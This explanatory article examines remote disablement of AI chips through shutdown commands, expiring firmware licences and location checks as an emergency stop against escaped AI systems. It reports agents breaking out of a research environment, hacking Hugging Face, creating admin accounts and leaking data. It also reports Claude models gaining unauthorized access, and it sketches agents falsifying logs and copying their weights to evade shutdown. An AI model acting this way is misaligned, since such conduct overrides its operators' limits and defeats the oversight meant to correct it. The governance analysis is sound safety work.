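# Remote disablement of AI accelerators as an emergency stop

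## What it would mean to switch off an AI chip remotely

Remote disablement of AI accelerators means shutting down, from a distance, the chips that train and run large AI models, with or without the consent of the company that owns them. Researchers have published designs for this since 2024, at first mostly to keep American chips from users who shouldn't have them. More recently, some of these researchers and some lawmakers have also seen it as a last resort against an AI system that has escaped its operators. An emergency halt means deliberately stopping many accelerators at once to contain a dangerous AI system. As of December 2026, it remains a proposal.

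### The chips, and the software that starts them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), which descends from chips that drew images on screens. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the accelerators run text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

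No single chip could do that training, so engineers spread it over a cluster, a large group of accelerators that constantly exchange results over fast links. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how governments could regulate AI through its hardware, reports that these clusters usually contain thousands of chips. Once training ends, the developer copies the weights onto other accelerators, which use them to answer requests. Running one copy takes far less computing power than training did, and a developer can run many copies at once. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of emergency power cuts, concludes that the sites that could run a dangerous model are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the sites that could have produced it.

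The driver and the firmware are the two layers of software that matter for stopping a chip. The driver sends jobs to the chip. It runs in the operating system of the server, the computer that houses the accelerator, and whoever controls the server can alter or replace it. Firmware runs on the chip itself and starts it up. Many modern accelerators will start only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

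To sign firmware, the manufacturer combines the file with a secret number, the signing key, to produce a signature that is sent with the file. The chip stores a matching public number, which it uses to check that the signature was made with the signing key and that the file has not changed since. An attacker who reads the public number out of the chip cannot use it to make new signatures. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, applies the same principle to accept only legitimate firmware and operating systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) uses it as an example of how ordinary such checks are.

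Drawing on Nvidia's public description of the H100, a widely used accelerator, Petrie (2024) found in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that the chip checks its firmware before starting and has rollback protection. Rollback protection is a version counter that only moves upward, which keeps an owner from going back to older, less restricted firmware. Nvidia therefore already decides, by signing or not signing, what low-level code an H100 will run. To use that power as an emergency stop, the company would have to write firmware that can disable the chip, and somebody would have to get owners to install it. Petrie estimated that an update could bring such firmware to chips already sold within a year, and suggested that governments compel the update or make future export approval depend on it.

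### Four things that people call a kill switch

In public debate, "kill switch" refers to at least four different devices, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to argue about another. The devices differ most in who can operate them and whether the chip's owner can prevent their use.

Most people picture a shutdown command, a signal that tells a chip to stop working. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes the factory version as one big switch that shuts off all the machines. If the chip's own firmware or circuitry acts on the command, the owner's software cannot override it, but the command still has to reach the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) rejects an "off" signal for that reason, since nobody can reliably send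 one to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no internet connection.

An operating licence is a signed permission to run a chip for a limited time or a limited amount of work. A locked chip stops or slows down without a current licence, so the authorizer, the body that issues licences, can stop or slow a chip by not renewing its licence. Nitzberg described an extreme form to Hall, in which every data-centre chip needs a message from the authorities each minute to keep operating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a gentler scheme from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which a GPU whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its computing performance. For an AI system that needs thousands of chips at full speed, this would probably have nearly the same effect as switching them off.

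Location verification checks roughly where a chip is. Servers at known places send the chip a challenge and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats this separately from licensing, as a way for owners to show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. The check can stop a chip only if the chip's operation depends on the result, as *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes for the next generation of chips, which would have to prove their location "in order to function". A law could therefore require location checks without creating a kill switch, though the checks could form part of one.

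Another category is containment controls, which the chip's owner or the operator of the AI system holds. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* groups several of these with the CNAS chip licence. At OpenAI, a monitoring system alerts staff when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) seems to be doing something dangerous, and the staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single request or for a whole company account. In September 2026, Nvidia introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform. Qureshi (2026), in *Nvidia Introduces “Killswitch” to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue*, describes it as open-source software combined with hardware watchdogs. According to Lacsina, in *Nvidia builds hardware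 ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, its Sentry component can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Although both headlines refer to a kill switch, Sentry acts on the agent and does not give anyone remote control over the accelerator.

Only a shutdown command or an operating licence can stop a chip against its owner's will. If the owner cuts the chip off from the outside world, only the licence still works, and even that fails if the owner can bypass the mechanism that enforces it.

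A company that controls its own servers can unplug them in an emergency, and Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial". Vermeer thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Colgan and colleagues list cases where they would not be enough: the developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons; it may have lost control of the system; the AI system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it; or the people in charge may fail to agree in time that anything is wrong. They add that a capable AI system could cause all of these at once by deceiving or coercing staff and feeding them falsified logs. The best reason for having a stop that the owner does not control is that, in this situation, the owner's controls are the ones the AI system is most likely to have captured already.

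Sastry and colleagues warned that malicious people or a misaligned AI system could use a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and in some cases endangering people. They thought such a mechanism might be warranted only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

The chip is one of several places to stop an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) sorts the options by layer, from hardware to software, with different organisations controlling each layer. Revoking an AI system's software access is quick and narrow, but Colgan and colleagues point out that the system may hold credentials nobody knows about, or have copies running elsewhere. Cutting the network fails if one path stays open. Cutting grid power may fail because data centres have backup generation. A lock inside the chip would avoid these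 obstacles if the chips running the dangerous system have the lock and the authorizer stops the right ones.

### From smuggled chips to escaped AI systems

The idea began with trade policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department later asked for technical mechanisms that could support the controls. Smugglers were already moving chips. In January 2024, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. CNAS had in mind owners who had acquired chips in breach of an export agreement or who refused to take part in a legally required check. The design appealed to chipmakers commercially because Washington might be able to loosen its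 blanket bans if the module could be used to enforce the rules on buyers.

RAND researchers set out their own version of offline licensing, and in February 2024 Sastry and colleagues discussed the idea under the name "hardware-based remote enforcement". In their sketch, a small co-processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator periodically renews. If the certificate expires, the chip stops or slows down. Their worked example was again export control, but they introduced the mechanism as a tool for situations of catastrophic risk, and the press focused on that use. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* presented it as a way to shut down an AI system that misbehaves.

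Emergency use was an early side benefit of remote disablement. Petrie's 2024 design is typical. It mostly concerns stolen and smuggled chips, but also notes that regulators could withhold licences more broadly if a frontier AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. A year later, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) made emergency use central. It set out a research agenda for an international "Off Switch", with questions including whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so. Halting development is still a different aim from containing one escaped system, because a halt can be worthwhile even if it takes weeks, while containment may need to happen sooner.

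The events of 2026 made containment the pressing case. In what Axios calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) recounts the incident as one of a series of "rogue" AI incidents that summer. By mid-September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had floated mandatory kill switches, and a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act was in committee in Congress. According to Hall, the bill would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their own products, so it concerns containment controls more than locks on chips.

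The designs still reflect the older purpose. Ma and Forzani (2026) observe in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that earlier proposals guard against people who should not hold the chip, and give little attention to a frontier model acting as an insider. If a chip has been smuggled, the authorizer can decline to renew a licence that the holder should never have had. In an emergency, the chips belong to lawful customers with valid licences, and the adversary may be a model running on the same servers that the licences pass through.

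### What exists in December 2026

The parts of a remote off switch that already work and are on the market either leave the owner in charge or check a chip without stopping it. The H100 uses signed firmware and secure start-up. Companies also sell hardware with functions that a licence unlocks, such as Intel On Demand, to which RAND compared its own scheme. The containment controls from OpenAI, MuleSoft and Nvidia also exist, but they remain under their operators' control.

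Location checks have come closest to use. In December 2025 Nvidia announced opt-in software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software could estimate which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The customer installs the software, which can read data but cannot change a GPU's configuration or operation. In a statement to Reuters, reproduced by Wccftech, Nvidia said its GPUs have no feature that allows the company or a remote actor to disable them. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that they should not have one.

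Mechanisms that would stop a chip against its owner's will have been proposed but not built. In April 2026, Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Ansari rated software-based location checks "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. Off-switches inside the chip and remote disablement were both placed in the "requires R&D" tier, for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also rated remote disablement as speculative on political grounds, because many states would not accept foreign control over their chips. In January 2024, CNAS had estimated that leading firms could achieve the necessary hardware security in 18 months to four years of serious effort. That period begins only when a chipmaker starts the work, and the new chips would then still have to replace the old ones.

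## Would disabling chips stop a model that is already running?

An emergency halt that reached every chip running a dangerous model would stop it, even in the middle of a sentence, because the model has to run a calculation with its weights for every word it writes and every command it sends. Whether that ended the emergency would depend on whether the halt reached every copy and how much damage the copies had already done.

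### What a halt leaves behind

Halting the chips doesn't erase the model's weights, which are stored in a file on disk. A model with one trillion weights (usually called parameters), each stored in 4 bits, takes up 4 trillion bits, or 500 GB, which fits on a portable drive. Storing weights in 4 bits is a common way to shrink a model, with some loss of accuracy. When the chips come back on, anyone who has the file can start the same model again. A halt therefore gives people time, which they have to use to find the copies and delete them or lock them away.

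Halting a model does not undo what it has already done. An AI agent does much of its work through ordinary servers without AI chips, and any program it has started on one of them keeps running after the model stops. Passwords it has stolen still work until somebody changes them, and private data it has published stays public.

Halting a model's training is usually easier than halting its use. The chips in a training cluster work together on one calculation, so losing some of them interrupts the whole run, and engineers have to restart it on the remaining chips. Copies of a model in use run independently of each other, so if a halt stops nine out of ten, the tenth keeps running.

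In its *Summary* (2026) of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats the international "off switch" as a step towards a possible moratorium on frontier development. Governments could enforce such a moratorium at the largest clusters without shutting down any existing model.

Training a model and running it overlap in practice, because models also act during training. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt tasks and rewards success, and many of the tasks now involve using computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs were already leaving each other unauthorized messages in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. A halt that covered only models in public service would not have stopped these agents.

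### A model in its developer's own data centres

A chip halt can completely stop a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but anything its agents had started on other people's computers would keep running. The authorizer would need to know which clusters were running the model, and probably only the developer could identify them. Even the developer might have to search because, as Axios points out, a powerful system runs across many machines and has no single plug. The developer can also stop the model without a chip lock, so the lock matters only if the developer can't or won't do so.

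In the Hugging Face incident, the models were running in OpenAI's own research environment and reached outside systems from there. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Agents got onto the internet, looked for answers to their test questions, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

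Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company's staff connected it to the break-in the next day. A chip halt ordered as soon as the monitoring flagged the activity would have come six days too late to help Hugging Face.

It might have shortened what followed. From 13 July the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI stopped the evaluations soon after the alert, but clearing out the models took longer:

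- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, and they had locked down the weights.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic and which staff had only just identified.

Halting every accelerator in the research environment would have stopped that last version even if nobody knew it existed. This is the main advantage of acting on chips rather than models. The disadvantage is that every other job on the same chips stops too.

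Halting the models would still have left damage to repair. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. One agent had also copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, which a halt could not have undone.

OpenAI was able to stop its agents throughout but did so late. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day. An outside authority would have known less than the staff who made the June decision, and would presumably have waited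 longer. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. With that much warning, an ordinary stop by the owner would probably have been enough.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that an incident can go unnoticed, in which case nobody would order a halt. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the company reviewed its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reports that two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's admission. Even under that act, developers would still need a reason to use their switch.

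The cluster that the agents controlled on 19 July supported OpenAI's virtual machines. A lock on the chips would have mattered more if the agents had gained similar control over the software that starts and stops jobs on the accelerators, because OpenAI could then no longer have trusted its own stop command. Even then, its staff could have cut the power to their own buildings.

### A copy on rented or stolen cloud capacity

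A copy that gets out needs far less hardware than its developer has. The common version of Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so seven of these chips can hold the trillion-parameter model's 500 GB of weights. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of tasks. A standard server with eight of these chips has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for working memory.

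The largest downloadable models are bigger than this. The investor Tunguz gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, and 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes 1,400 GB and Qwen 3.8 takes 1,200 GB. With 80 GB chips, that means 18 chips for Kimi K3 and exactly 15 for Qwen 3.8 before any working memory, or two to three servers. Seven chips with 200 GB each would hold Kimi K3. A cloud company that rents out tens of thousands of chips has no obvious reason to notice a customer who rents three servers.

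A developer can't switch off a copy of its model that runs on hardware it doesn't control, so a switch held by someone else becomes more valuable. Colgan and colleagues think this is the situation in which authorities would most want to force a shutdown. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer controls neither the agent nor the hardware.

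They call this a middle range of danger, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that somebody can identify. The company in charge can deal with a milder problem, and in a civilizational emergency, officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles. They also write that, whatever the law allows, a shutdown is unlikely to work if the system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

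For the middle range, they found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough. If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, officials would realistically need a court order. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while they are still obtaining it. Cutting grid power is also at best a weak backstop, because on-site backup power can keep a data centre running after it loses its grid connection, as happened in two recent events.

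A chip lock would work even if the data center had backup generators. If the law that created the lock also specified who may use it, officials might not need to go to court first. They could also use it to disable chips abroad, where an American court order might have no force, provided those chips had the lock and depended on the same authorizer.

Disabling the chips would not undo any copying the agent had done before the shutdown. Sending 500 GB takes 67 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and less than seven minutes at ten. An agent that expects a shutdown could therefore copy itself elsewhere in about an hour or less if it has access to other hardware that can run it, although a transfer of that size might reveal the attempt.

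The authorizer would need to know that an agent is behind the break-ins, which customer's account it is running under, and which chips that customer is using. The data centre's owner knows which chips the customer is using and can usually just switch the servers off. If the agent is running on stolen capacity under an unwitting customer's account, the cloud company has every reason to help, and the hard part is finding the right account. A halt saves time here only if the authorizer is willing to stop a whole building or region before anyone has identified the agent's chips, which would also cut off all the other customers there.

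### Copies on many small machines

A model is hardest to stop when copies of it run on many small machines whose owners don't know about them or won't cooperate. An escaped model might copy itself onto such machines. Copies can also spread without an escape, because developers publish the weights of some very capable models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long these models take to reach scores that the best closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own capability index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

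Both figures are for general ability, and the lag in any one dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Still, if a closed model had become dangerous enough in December 2026 to justify an emergency halt, people could probably download a model of similar ability by the following spring. Even a halt that contained the first model perfectly would then have delayed the danger by only a few months.

A chip halt would stop copies running on locked chips. It would miss copies on chips without locks and on ordinary processors, which can run a large model from conventional memory, though much more slowly. Nobody would have a list of the machines running the model, so the authorizer would have to stop every locked chip. Vermeer, the RAND researcher, told Hall that shutting a system down on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

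The memory calculation shows why. Suppose, for the sake of round numbers, that the world has 5 million accelerators with 80 GB each:

| Share of chips halted | Chips still running | Room for copies of a 1-trillion-parameter model (7 chips each) | Room for copies of Kimi K3 (18 chips each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500,000 | about 71,000 | about 28,000 |
| 99% | 50,000 | about 7,100 | about 2,800 |
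| 99.9% | 5,000 | about 710 | about 280 |
| 99.99% | 500 | 71 | 27 |
| 99.9999% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

These are upper limits, because the surviving chips would have to be close together, with fast links between them, and the model would have to get access to them. But even if only one in a hundred of the surviving chips were usable, a halt that was 99.9% complete would leave enough to run seven copies of the smaller model. To rule out even one copy by the number of chips alone, the halt could miss no more than six chips in 5 million. No recall or software update works that well, and it seems safe to assume that no chip halt would either.

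For most purposes, disabling chips wouldn't have to stop every copy of a running model. A few hundred copies are much less dangerous than tens of thousands, because an AI system with less computing power gets less done. OpenAI's incident supports this, since the agents behind it used unusually large amounts of computation and became more capable by pooling work across tests that should have been separate.

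Slowing the chips would help as well. If a lock had cut them to 1% of their speed, and if chip speed limited how fast the agents worked, the 13 hours the agents needed inside Hugging Face would have become about 54 days, giving Hugging Face weeks to notice. A partial halt could also end most large training runs, since these need thousands of chips in one place and the surviving chips would be scattered.

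A sensible aim for a worldwide halt is therefore to cut off most of a system's computing power for a limited time, while people look for whatever is still running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". A halt could help a great deal with the first kind, for example when a model has scattered a few copies around the world but still runs mostly in large data centres. If a few hundred hidden copies are enough to cause a catastrophe, a halt would probably come too late. For the impossible cases, the paper recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI system has less to attack.

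### The alternatives once a model has spread worldwide

An incomplete chip halt might still be worth having if the other options are worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of those options. It assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It considers only measures that could work globally and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, so it excludes cutting power to particular data centres.

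One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and large computing facilities would perhaps provide more shielding than most buildings. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike. The pulse might also do more harm to the power grid than to the AI system, and people would need the grid to fight back.

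Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States has some leverage over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are headquartered there. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to organise its removal from every infected machine without using the internet.

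The third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options but highly speculative, partly because people might lose control of these programs too. Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably can't reliably stop an AI system that has already spread worldwide, so prevention matters most.

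Vermeer did not assess chip locks, and left "alternative hardware-based options" to future work. A lock would compare well with all three options on collateral damage, because it would leave the power grid, the telephone network and most ordinary computers alone. Locks would have to be added to millions of chips before an emergency, which fits Vermeer's conclusion that planning and coordination before a crisis could make more options available.

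Disabling chips shares a weakness with an internet shutdown, because it contains the AI system without removing it. It also conflicts with the option Vermeer rates highest, which is to have defenders' programs fight the rogue system. Vermeer suggests those programs might win because they could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to find computing power on scattered machines. Disabling every chip would switch off those data centres too. The authorizer would have to exempt enough chips for the defenders, and those chips would be an obvious target for an AI system skilled at breaking into computers.

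## Choosing between a shutdown command and a permission that expires

A shutdown command and an operating licence can both stop a chip. If no message gets through, a chip that relies on a shutdown command keeps working, while a licensed chip stops because it needs continued permission to run. The licence acts as a dead man's switch, like the pedal a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving.

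People who draft international agreements on AI haven't settled on either approach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals. Four included kill switches, and three included operating licences enforced by firmware. Only *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) included both.

### When no message arrives

An expiring licence works better than a shutdown command against someone who wants the chip to keep running. That person can defeat a shutdown command by keeping it from reaching the chip, which may only require unplugging a network cable. An AI system that had taken over the server could discard the command before the chip received it. Blocking messages doesn't defeat a licence, because the chip stops when the licence expires without being renewed. The attacker would have to forge the authorizer's signature or disable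 the check inside the chip, which should be much harder.

An authorizer that uses expiring licences doesn't need to find a chip to disable it. It can stop renewing licences for a whole class of chips, including those nobody can locate, and they will stop working when their licences expire.

The drawback is that every licensed chip stops if the authorizer's servers fail for longer than the chips' licences last. To prevent this, licences in Petrie's 2025 design last long enough, perhaps days, for people to restore contact another way, such as by using a satellite link or carrying licences on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes offline licensing as an international "pause button", also allows delivery on physical media. However, longer licences can also delay a deliberate halt.

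Even rare failures would add up in a large training run. If a cluster of 100,000 chips renewed every licence daily and one renewal in a million failed, one of the chips would stop every ten days on average, and the whole run might have to restart each time. Renewing early would help by leaving time to retry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* raises a similar concern about false alarms from tamper sensors, which could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips even if they were rare on any one chip.

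| Event | Chip with a shutdown command | Chip with an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| The authorizer orders a halt | Stops when the command arrives | Stops when its allowance runs out |
| The chip is offline or shielded | Keeps running | Stops when its allowance runs out, unless someone brings it a new licence |
| The authorizer's service fails | Keeps running | Stops if the failure outlasts its allowance |
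| Someone destroys every copy of the signing key | Keeps running, and nobody can stop it remotely | Stops for good when its allowance runs out |
| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can stop it | The thief can keep it running |

Losing the signing key would do more damage under licensing than with a shutdown command. Petrie warns that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Theft of the key would do more damage with a shutdown command, because the thief could halt chips around the world. Under licensing, a thief could sign licences to keep chips running through an emergency halt, but could not use the key to shut chips down.

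An expiring licence seems the better basis for containing an escaped AI system, because the system may control the servers that a shutdown command has to pass through. A command is faster, though, and an authorizer could use both methods by sending a command to every chip within reach and letting the licences expire on the others. Chips that support both methods would also have the weaknesses of both. For example, anyone who stole the key for the commands could stop chips that had valid licences.

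The choice would matter less if an agreement had already gathered the world's AI accelerators into monitored buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of such a building can cut the power to all its chips from one place. In their scheme, firmware licensing mainly helps by reducing the inspectors' work.

### How a firmware licence works

Offline licensing is the usual name for a system in which the chip checks its licence by itself, without a live connection to the authorizer. The chip's owner can pass the messages back and forth. In firmware, it could work like this:

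1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware. The firmware contains the authorizer's public number, so the owner cannot substitute a different authorizer without breaking the manufacturer's signature.
2. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and puts it in a request. The owner sends the request to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses its signing key to sign a licence for that nonce. The licence states how much work the chip may do. The owner loads it onto the chip.
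4. The firmware checks the signature and the nonce. If anyone has altered the licence, the signature won't match. If the owner tries to reuse an old licence, the nonce won't match.
5. The firmware adds the allowance to a meter. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down.
6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another licence.

In the main version of Petrie's 2024 design, each licence names one chip and has a number. The chip permanently records the highest number it has used and accepts only higher ones, so the owner can load several licences in advance. This is convenient for a data centre kept offline for security. The design keeps the nonce as a fallback for chips without suitable memory.

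Licences that never expire are a problem for an emergency halt because they can be saved for later. Petrie's example licence has no expiry date and allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days. But an owner, or an AI system that had taken over the owner's servers, could save ten of these licences and run the chip for almost two months after the authorizer stopped issuing more.

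Petrie suggests that before issuing new licences, the authorizer could require a signed report from the chip showing that it had used the earlier ones. Nonces would prevent hoarding more directly, provided the chip had only one request open at a time and limited the allowance it could build up.

Numbered licences also use up memory. Petrie proposes recording the numbers in fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept one licence every 18 days over a five-year life. That might be enough to catch smugglers, but it is very slow for an emergency.

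With nonces, the chip doesn't need this record, but it has to get a new answer from the authorizer every time it starts. If a storm cut off a data centre's power and network connection, the chips would stay off after the power returned, until somebody brought them licences.

Designers must also decide what the chip should count. Petrie chose clock cycles because all AI chips can count them and the aim is only to switch a chip on or off. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024) lists alternatives, including running time, energy, calculations and data moved to memory.

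*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, adds that a chip without a licence could lose only one ability. If it could no longer exchange data quickly with other chips, it would be much less useful for training or for running a model too big for one chip. It could still do small jobs, so a mistaken halt would do its owner less harm.

### What the designs rely on, and what exists

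Petrie's design relies on signed firmware and rollback protection, both of which the H100 has. It also relies on memory that keeps its contents without power and that an attacker can't easily change. Petrie infers that the H100 has this too, because rollback protection has to store the lowest permitted firmware version somewhere. It isn't clear how much of that memory is free to record used licences.

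RAND's scheme would use the H100's existing performance counters, which track calculations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. As Ansari describes it, the licence would set maximum values for the counters, and additional logic would enforce them. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to measure a chip's use but the weakest against an adversary. Engineers designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware.

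CNAS found many of the necessary features in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Its proposed security module would add a way to force owners to install security fixes. CNAS saw licences in ordinary firmware as a first stage, for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tampering with the next chips would leave permanent signs that inspectors could check for. Later generations would resist tampering well enough to need fewer inspections.

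Petrie estimated that engineers could develop a firmware proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, but warned that the estimate was rough because the details of the chips aren't public. Including the rollout, Petrie estimated a year. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only the development of hardened hardware, and Ansari reports that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If a chipmaker started on both in December 2026, the firmware version might be in use by the end of 2027, and the hardened version would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

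The cost is less clear. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests only that the extra parts might not raise the price of advanced AI chips by a large percentage, because the chips are already so expensive.

One likely reason for the lack of a working prototype is that researchers outside the chip companies can't test one on an H100, which rejects firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. They have demonstrated related techniques on other hardware, or without changing the firmware:

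- In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, and the start-up Mithril Security showed that the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. CNAS presents this as evidence that its ideas are more than theory, although the demonstration locked a model and left the chip alone.
- *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) measures whether a GPU is busy without trusting the manufacturer's firmware. It gives the GPU timed puzzles, which take longer to solve when the chip is also doing other work. The method could provide a check on a meter in firmware, but it doesn't stop anything, and its developers have not yet tested it as a continuous monitor.
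- *WADJET* (2026) reports experiments on authorizing whole jobs on an FPGA accelerator. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, so researchers can try out a new design without having a chip made.

### Licence checks that companies already use

Nvidia already sells software that lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one server) share a GPU and slows down those without a licence. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts at full capability and tries to borrow a licence over the network. If it has none after 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its GPUs. After 24 hours, the limit falls to three frames per second and CUDA stops working.

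Most AI software for Nvidia chips depends on CUDA, so disabling CUDA is almost the same as switching the GPU off for AI work. Nvidia still disabled it on unlicensed virtual machines in March 2026. Nvidia's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) explains that a graphics benchmark crashes on such a machine because CUDA is disabled, and classifies this as "Not an NVIDIA bug".

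The scheme shows that a large company can routinely run licence checks and that customers accept them. It would make a poor emergency stop, though, because Nvidia built it to collect payment from customers who mostly intend to pay. The countdown begins when the virtual machine starts, so restarting an unlicensed machine should give it another 20 minutes at full speed. In Petrie's design, an unlicensed chip does no computing, even just after it starts. For some uses of Nvidia's software, the contract requires a licence but there is no technical check.

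Nvidia also lets customers run the licence server themselves at sites without an internet connection (*License Server Overview*), so a licensing system can serve chips that are offline. In an emergency, however, the AI system might control everything in the data centre, including the licence server. The server would therefore have to be unable to create licences itself, and it could hold only a small supply of them.

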